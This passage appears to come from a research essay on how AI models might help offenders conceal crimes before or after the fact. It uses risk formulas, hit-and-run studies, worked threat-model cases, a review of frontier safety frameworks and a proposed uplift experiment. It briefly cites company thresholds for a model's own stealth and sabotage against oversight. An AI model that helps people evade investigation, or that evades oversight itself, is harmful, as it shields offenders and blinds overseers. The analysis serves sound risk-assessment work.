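Someone who has already offended faces a different choice. They can no longer avoid the offence, so they are comparing the risk of doing nothing with the risk of a cover-up. Let c₀ be the chance of punishment if they do nothing, c₁ the chance after a cover-up, and T the extra penalty for tampering with evidence. On these terms, a cover-up is worthwhile if:

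c₁ × (S + T) < c₀ × S

Suppose c₀ is 90% and tampering adds two years to the sentence. A person facing 20 years for the main offence gains from a cover-up if it lowers the chance of punishment below about 82%. A person facing one year gains only if it lowers the chance below 30%. The same tampering penalty therefore deters cover-ups much more strongly after a minor offence than after a grave one. Where the main charge carries a life sentence, as in the case where prosecutors dropped the tampering charge against Lee, T adds almost nothing.

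People therefore need less help from an AI model the more they have to hide. Even so, an improvement of 8 percentage points may be more than most improvisers can achieve, because cleaning up seems to do little to help killers escape. They may try anyway if they overrate the model's advice. The formula also leaves out cover-ups that make the main offence look worse.

### Drivers who leave the scene

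Researchers can use hit-and-run collisions to test whether people respond to such incentives within minutes. A sober, insured driver who stops may face little more than an insurance claim, but a drunk driver who stops may be prosecuted for a serious offence that leaving could hide. If drivers respond to incentives, a tougher drink-driving law should make drunk drivers more likely to flee, and a law that makes stopping less risky should make them less likely to flee.

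Theroux and Umbeck, in *Drunken Driving, Hit-and-Runs, and Bribery*, tested the first prediction with more than 450,000 accident reports from Ohio, which in March 1983 made it easier to convict drunk drivers. French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, examined traffic deaths in all 50 states as the legal alcohol limit fell to 0.08%. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* studied a law that let immigrants without legal status get driving licences, which gave them less to fear from meeting the police. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023) also studied such laws in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*

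| Change in the law | Risk of stopping | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 1983: easier drink-driving convictions | Higher for drunk drivers | Drunk hit-and-runs rose about 8%; sober ones fell about 15% |
| All states, 1982 to 2008: lower alcohol limit | Higher for drivers who had been drinking | Hit-and-run deaths rose 8.3%; other traffic deaths did not change significantly |
| California, 2015: licences for immigrants | Lower for newly licensed drivers | Hit-and-runs fell 7% to 10%; total accidents did not change noticeably |
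| Four states, 1990 to 2019: licences for immigrants | Lower for newly licensed drivers | The hit-and-run share of deaths fell by between 20% and more than 50%, depending on the method |

(The size of the Californian effect, about 4,000 fewer hit-and-runs in 2015, comes from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Should States Give Driver’s Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?*. California is also one of the four states in the last row.)

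The results are consistent with each other. The licence laws are especially useful evidence because they made it safer to stop after a crash without much changing the number of crashes. In Ohio, drunk hit-and-runs increased even though drivers in accidents were about 20% less likely to have been drinking. The tougher law seems to have deterred some people from driving drunk while giving those who still did a stronger reason to flee.

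Each study has weaknesses. Theroux and Umbeck could count only solved hit-and-runs, about a third of the total. French and Gumus did not know which of the fleeing drivers were drunk and could not confirm why deaths increased. They found the increase mainly in states that changed their limit under federal pressure, around the time of a national police campaign against drink-driving. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula mainly compared four states that issued licences with only two that did not.

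The interviews with British drivers suggest that a minority weigh up the consequences. Besides the ten who left deliberately, Hopkins and Chivers describe seven whose judgement was impaired, mostly by alcohol. Four of these seven knew that staying would mean prosecution for drink-driving. Counting the ten, 14 of the 52 drivers had a penalty in mind. One disqualified driver ran because he "had a chance of going back to prison" if the police found him there.

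These accounts are compatible with the statistics, because hit-and-runs can rise by 8% even if most drivers never think about the law. Some people appear to respond to incentives within minutes, even when drunk. But a driver could have decided before the trip to flee if anything went wrong, and none of the studies can distinguish that from a decision made at the roadside.

Raising the penalty for one way of evading detection can also lead offenders to try another. Theroux and Umbeck suggest that Ohio could punish leaving the scene as severely as drunk driving, but warn that more drivers might then bribe witnesses to delay reporting the accident. They looked for signs of such bribes but found too few suitable cases to draw a conclusion.

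A chatbot could make these incentives clearer to a driver who would otherwise have acted on instinct. French and Gumus report that, until 2014, a drunk driver in Florida faced a lighter penalty for leaving the scene of a fatal collision than for staying and being charged with drink-driving. An accurate comparison of the two penalties would have given such a driver a reason to leave, possibly with a victim still alive on the road.

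## How to weight and test the two phases in a threat model

AI help in the two phases can lead to different kinds of harm, such as a bombing that the police would otherwise have prevented, a killer's escape or a network intrusion that runs for two extra days. To compare the phases, a threat model has to measure these harms in one unit and multiply each by how often it happens because of AI help.

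### From words to a formula

Risk analysts often multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this form for biological attacks:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm of a success. To get P, analysts multiply the attacker's chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

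Someone may notice and stop a plot at any of several stages. Suppose there are three, and a plotter has an 80% chance of getting past each. About 51% of plots would get past all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If AI raised the chance at one stage to 90%, about 58% would.

Each extra plot that gets through does the full harm of the offence. In words, then:

extra harm from advance concealment = plots × fall in the chance of interdiction × harm of the offence

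A cover-up can't add that harm, because the offence has already happened. It does harm later, when the offender escapes and offends again, when others see offenders escape and are less deterred, or when the police suspect the wrong person and a family never learns what happened. If the incident is still going on, each day before discovery adds to the harm.

extra harm from a cover-up = offences × fall in the chance of capture × later harm per escape + undetected incidents × extra days × harm per day

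In symbols, with A for advance concealment and C for cover-up:

A = N × Δi × H

C = M × Δc × L + K × Δt × h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Plots in a year |
| Δi | Fall in the chance of interdiction |
| H | Harm of one completed offence |
| M | Offences that have taken place |
| Δc | Fall in the chance of capture |
| L | Later harm for each offender who escapes |
| K | Incidents that nobody has discovered yet |
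| Δt | Extra days before discovery |
| h | Harm per day |

For simplicity, the formula for A assumes that every plot succeeds unless someone stops it. Δi and Δc are averages over all offenders, including those who never use an AI model. If 30% of killers got and used advice that lowered their chance of capture by 10 percentage points, Δc would be 3 percentage points.

A planner's precautions can also make capture less likely after the offence. That benefit is worth M × Δc × L, as for a cover-up, but in a comparison of the two phases it should count under advance concealment if the planner got the advice before the offence.

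The factors multiply, unlike the parts of Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts. A test of an AI model can help estimate Δi, Δc and Δt, but not the other factors. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) likewise criticizes cybersecurity tests for measuring what a model can do but not how often attackers would use it or how much damage would follow.

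### Three worked cases

All the numbers in these cases are invented.

(a) Ten groups a year each plot a mass attack that would do 100 units of harm. The authorities stop half of the plots, and AI help with concealment lowers that share to 45%. After the five attacks that would have happened without AI help, AI help with covering up lowers the attackers' chance of capture from 95% to 90%. Each attacker who escapes does another 20 units of harm.

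(b) In a large country, 1,000 people a year kill someone without planning to. AI help lowers the chance of capture from 60% to 57%, and each escape leads to 0.1 units of later harm.

(c) Twenty frauds or network intrusions are under way, and each does one unit of harm a day. AI help with hiding them delays discovery from day 10 to day 12.

| Case | Advance concealment | Cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Planned attacks | 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50 units | 5 × 0.05 × 20 = 5 units |
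| (b) Unplanned killings | 0 units | 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 units |
| (c) Continuing incidents | Not included | 20 × 2 × 1 = 40 units |

In case (a), AI help with advance concealment does ten times as much harm as help with covering up, even though AI lowers the chances of interdiction and capture by the same five points. Adding the two figures slightly understates their combined effect, because with both kinds of help there are 5.5 attacks instead of 5, and the people behind the extra half an attack may escape too. Including this brings the total to 56 units.

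In case (b), there was no plan that could have been stopped, so all the harm comes from covering up. If a unit is one death, the 30 extra escapes lead to three more deaths. The total is small because most people who kill on impulse are assumed not to kill again.

The figure for cover-up is largest in case (c), although the help doesn't let anyone escape for good. The extra harm would still be 40 units even if all the perpetrators were in custody on day 12.

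The choice of unit does not affect the ranking within each case, but it matters when comparing different cases, because someone has to decide how many days of fraud are as bad as one death.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

In case (a), cover-up would do more harm than advance concealment if any one of these were true and the other numbers stayed the same:

- AI lowers the chance of interdiction by less than half a percentage point.
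- AI lowers the chance of capture by more than 50 points.
- Each escape leads to more than 200 units of later harm, the equivalent of two more attacks.

The first is the most plausible, because planners may already hide well enough that AI adds almost nothing. The number of plots the authorities stop now also limits the possible benefit. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions a potential lack of early warning signs as one reason to give chemical and biological attacks high priority. If the authorities would have stopped only 2% of such plots, perfect concealment could add at most 20 units in case (a), not 50.

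The number of plots can also change. If the prospect of help with a cover-up persuaded one more group a year to attempt an attack, that group would have a 50% chance of carrying it out and would add 50 units. Help with cover-up would then account for 55 units and help with advance concealment for 50. The Danish DNA study suggests that some offenders respond strongly to the chance of detection, but those were mostly ordinary offenders. People willing to plan an attack despite a 95% chance of capture afterwards probably care less about detection.

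*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides expected harm into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase both attempts and successes, but rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use these phrases to stand for ranges of probability. A threat model for concealment should also use ranges, since nobody has measured most of its inputs. In case (a), for example, AI might lower the chance of interdiction by 0 to 10 points, and each escape might lead to 5 to 50 units of later harm. Advance concealment would then add 0 to 100 units, and cover-up about 1 to 13. Advance concealment adds more harm over most of that range, but not all of it.

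The effect in case (b) can change sign if the advice is bad. If chat logs and botched clean-ups raised the chance of capture from 60% to 61%, AI would prevent one unit of harm. The ranking can also reverse if some killings are planned. If people also planned 100 killings a year, each doing one unit of harm if carried out, and AI lowered the chance that someone prevents each one from 20% to 15%, advance concealment would add five units of harm. That is more than the three from cover-up, even though there are ten times as many unplanned killings.

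Case (c) leaves out the attempts that defenders block. Suppose there were 40 attempts and defenders blocked half of them, leaving the 20 incidents. Each incident does 10 units of harm by day 10. If AI help with advance concealment lowered the share blocked from 50% to 45%, there would be two more incidents and 20 more units of harm, half as much as the two-day delay adds. If the share fell below 40%, advance concealment would add more harm than the delay.

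The delay also matters less if most of the harm comes early, as it did in the data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. If the intruder prepared the clean-up before breaking in, the 40 units count as advance concealment.

### Attackers who do not intend to escape

Some attackers expect to die or be arrested, and some want the public to know who they are. Help with avoiding capture afterward is worth nothing to them. If all the plotters in case (a) were like this, the figure for cover-up would fall from 5 units to 0. The 50 units from advance concealment would remain, because these attackers still need to avoid attention until the attack.

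The case for worrying about early help is especially clear with offenders who expect to die. The threat of punishment does little to deter them, so stopping the plot is the main protection.

There are exceptions. An accomplice who supplied the weapon may want to escape and supply someone else. An attacker who expected to die may survive and have to improvise. The harm may also continue after the attacker dies. If doctors mistook the deliberate release of a pathogen for a natural outbreak, they might respond more slowly, and each day of delay would add harm.

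### Small attacks in a series

Cover-up also matters more when an attacker needs to strike several times. In the same risk report, Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones, partly because a catastrophe would probably take many smaller chemical attacks. The authorities would therefore have chances to detect the attacker before the total harm became catastrophic, provided the attacker failed to cover up the earlier attacks.

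Suppose an attacker wants to carry out ten small attacks and has a 50% chance of capture after each. The attacker will carry out about 2.0 attacks on average, and the chance of completing all ten, the worst outcome, is about 0.2%. If help with covering up lowers the chance of capture after each attack to 40%, the average rises by about a quarter, to 2.5, and the chance of completing all ten rises about fivefold, to 1%.

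When a serial offender covers up a third attack, the cover-up is also advance concealment for the fourth. In a threat model for serial offenders, the estimate of L should therefore use the full harm of the next attack rather than a small allowance for later harm.

### What existing frameworks cover

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish for severe risks from their models all concentrate on help given before or during an attack. The published lists of stages that researchers use to design biological and cyber tests have much the same focus.

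| Document | Hiding before or during an attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Mentions remaining undetected only for nuclear and radiological threats | No category for escaping investigators |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Covers "development, preparation, and/or execution" without naming concealment | No misuse level for it |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Covers creating or obtaining chemical and biological weapons and deploying them, without naming concealment | No threshold for it |
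| Frontier Model Forum's list for biological tests | Includes hiding orders and evading export controls | Covers increasing an attack's social impact, but not escape |
| Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* | Tests avoiding discovery and attribution | The last stage is the attacker achieving their aims |

These documents cover much larger harms than a dented car. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It was still applying the framework this summer, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

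Leaving out the aftermath is usually defensible for harm on that scale because, as case (a) shows, a single attack does far more harm than one attacker's escape. OpenAI also tracks a risk closely only if its harms are felt at once or can't feasibly be remedied. Many continuing frauds and intrusions would not qualify, because the harm grows slowly and someone can stop it once they notice.

None of the three companies sets a separate threshold for help with avoiding being stopped before an attack. This gap is harder to justify than the one after an attack, because when an attack would do enormous harm, even a small drop in the chance of stopping it matters. Google's wording is broad enough to cover such help as part of preparation. But a test of weapons knowledge alone would miss a model that is poor at designing a weapon but good at keeping the project secret.

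The companies do treat hiding as a danger when the AI model itself might be doing it. Google has a capability level for stealth, which it defines as a model's ability to get around basic oversight. Anthropic recommends checking that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, and notes that such sabotage would generally be unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to people who use a model to hide a plot from the police.

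The Frontier Model Forum divides the making of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. Testers who follow this list would examine concealment mainly as part of acquisition, because the examples of concealment appear there. They could miss a model that helps a plotter explain away suspicious behaviour to colleagues or family during another step.

Cyber tests include more on hiding. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 security challenges. It solved 40% of those on operational security (avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting) but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model is long out of date, but the contrast supports their point that tests often overlook evasion. Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave evasion more weight in their set of 100 questions, 23 of which touched on defence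 evasion, more than on any other tactic.

The formula needs separate scores for different parts of operational security. Avoiding discovery before an attack changes Δi, avoiding it during a long intrusion changes Δt, and avoiding attribution changes Δc. A model could be good at one of these and useless at another, and the harm would depend heavily on which.

Companies' reports do not fully make up for the missing tests either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) sorts misuse into seven areas, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse, but none is the cover-up of ordinary crime. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers catastrophic risks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's three threat models are misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, none of which fits someone like Schaefer.

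### A test that compares the two phases

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of misuse into three questions: whether a model can help with a harmful task at all, how well it helps, and whether people use it that way. Chat logs and banned accounts are evidence on the third question, but they under-represent secretive users. To compare how well AI helps before and after an offence, researchers would need a controlled experiment that uses the same offence in both phases.

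The offence should be minor and fictional. Suppose an employee takes a sealed envelope from a mock office. Researchers tell some volunteers that they will take the envelope in three days, and ask them to write a plan for avoiding suspicion. They tell the others that they took it on impulse an hour ago, and ask what they will do now. The office, staff and envelope are the same for both groups.

Within each phase, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use no tools, a search engine or an AI model. The search group provides the baseline, and the group without tools shows how much of that baseline comes from search. A fourth group could use the same AI model without safeguards. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether low uplift comes from poor advice or only from refusals.

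Time limits should be realistic, so the planners get three days and the improvisers perhaps 40 minutes. But if the planners do better, the reason could be the extra time or that they started before any evidence existed. Two smaller sets of groups would separate these explanations, one with 40 minutes to plan the theft and the other with three days to respond after it.

The improvisers should face a fixed set of evidence. Researchers could prepare 20 leads, such as a witness's account and an entry record, including several that the improvisers can't remove because other people hold copies. For the planners, researchers would use written rules to decide which of the same 20 leads each plan prevents, so that no plan gets credit just for sounding clever.

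Experienced investigators would then score the results without knowing which tool anyone had used. One team would see only the planners' traces of preparation and decide whether to step in, which gives an estimate of Δi. Two other teams, one for the planners and one for the improvisers, would see the files after the theft. They would record which leads survive, how long they need to identify a suspect and whether they pick the right person. The number of surviving leads should be a secondary result, because one good lead may be enough.

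*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes expert ratings and statistical significance tests as main ways to quantify AI help with weapons, citing studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND as examples. In a concealment test, investigators could also check the ratings against whether they identified the person.

### Counting the evidence that asking creates

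Investigators should score every file twice, once without the volunteer's search history and chat log and once with them. False statements should count in both versions, because the police would learn of them anyway. The table gives invented figures for the share of volunteers whom investigators fail to identify.

| | Search engine | AI model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft, records unread | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
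| Before the theft, records read | 46% | 50% | 4 points |
| After the theft, records unread | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| After the theft, records read | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

If real investigators read such records in half of all cases, the average uplift would be 7 points before the theft and 1.5 points after it. A test that left out the records would overstate both figures and would not show that AI leaves some improvisers worse off.

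These are effects on people who had a tool and were told to use it. A threat modeller would still need to multiply them by the share of real offenders who ask an AI model to get Δc, and then multiply Δc by M and L. The test can't be used to measure that share, M or L.

### Lawful requests as controls

Some volunteers should play innocent people. One could play a colleague who was in the office and fears suspicion in the version after the theft, and another could play a manager trying to prevent theft in the version before it. Both would ask the same AI model for help, and lawyers would judge whether its answers were correct and useful.

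These controls let researchers compare, separately for each phase, how much help refusals keep from offenders and how much lawful help they withhold. Without the controls, a model that refused every question about the police would look safest.

Researchers should also count volunteers who abandon the plan, return the envelope or report what they did. If an AI model persuades more of them to do so than a search engine does, that is a benefit, and measuring only successful concealment would miss it. Volunteers must be free to choose these options without losing payment.

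### Restricted publication

A full account of such a test would show which plans worked and which leads investigators missed. The organisers could instead publish the design, the number of volunteers, the uplift in each phase and how often the AI wrongly refused lawful requests. Only a few reviewers would see the plans, transcripts and individual leads.

In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* already proposes three levels of disclosure, because publishing details of biological tests could make people aware of ways to misuse AI. But outsiders can't check results they can't see. Independent reviewers with full access would reduce that problem but not remove it.

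### Ethics, realism and cost

The ethical objection is that the test would teach people to get away with crimes. Researchers can limit this by using a trivial offence in an invented office and by not telling volunteers which parts of their plans worked. German psychologists have already asked volunteers to clean up a mock murder scene, a more disturbing task than hiding the theft of an envelope. Some risk remains because volunteers given the unrestricted model would read whatever it produced. That group could be made up of vetted professionals, though they would know more than most offenders.

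Realism is harder to achieve, because volunteers don't fear prison and researchers can't ethically make them feel as if they had just killed someone. Researchers could offer a bonus for avoiding identification and add mild time pressure, but this would reproduce only a little of the fear. It is also unclear whether real fear would make AI advice more or less useful.

Researchers could partly check realism by giving the investigators some files from closed real cases alongside the invented ones. If the investigators failed to identify suspects whom the police had caught easily, the scoring would be too lenient. The test would still be more convincing for comparing the phases than for estimating how many real offenders escape. Even the comparison could be wrong, because the absence of real fear affects the improvisers more than the planners.

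A null result would also be weak evidence of safety. Goldstein and Sastry point out that testers may miss something a model can do, which a different prompt or an added tool might reveal. The result would apply only to those volunteers using that model in that way.

The test would also need many participants. In the invented results with records unread, AI adds 10 points before the theft and 4 after it, a gap of 6 points. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is 6,000 people in all, more than four times as many as in the trial of medical advice. Detecting a gap of 20 points would take fewer than 200 people per group, so a smaller test could still show whether the difference between the phases is large.

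Researchers could save money by giving each volunteer several scenarios, and by reusing the results from the groups without AI and repeating only the AI groups when a new model appears. The reused results would stay valid for a year or two at most, because search engines change as well. Replacing the volunteers with simulated users would be cheaper still, but the medical trial showed how badly a model's performance alone can predict what people achieve with it.

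AI companies already pay for human trials when they think the danger is serious enough. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Adding a concealment task to trials like these would cost much less than running a separate trial. Testers could ask the same volunteers how they would keep the project from being noticed, and have investigators score the answers. This would test only advance concealment, but for attacks on this scale, that is usually the phase in which AI help could do the most harm.
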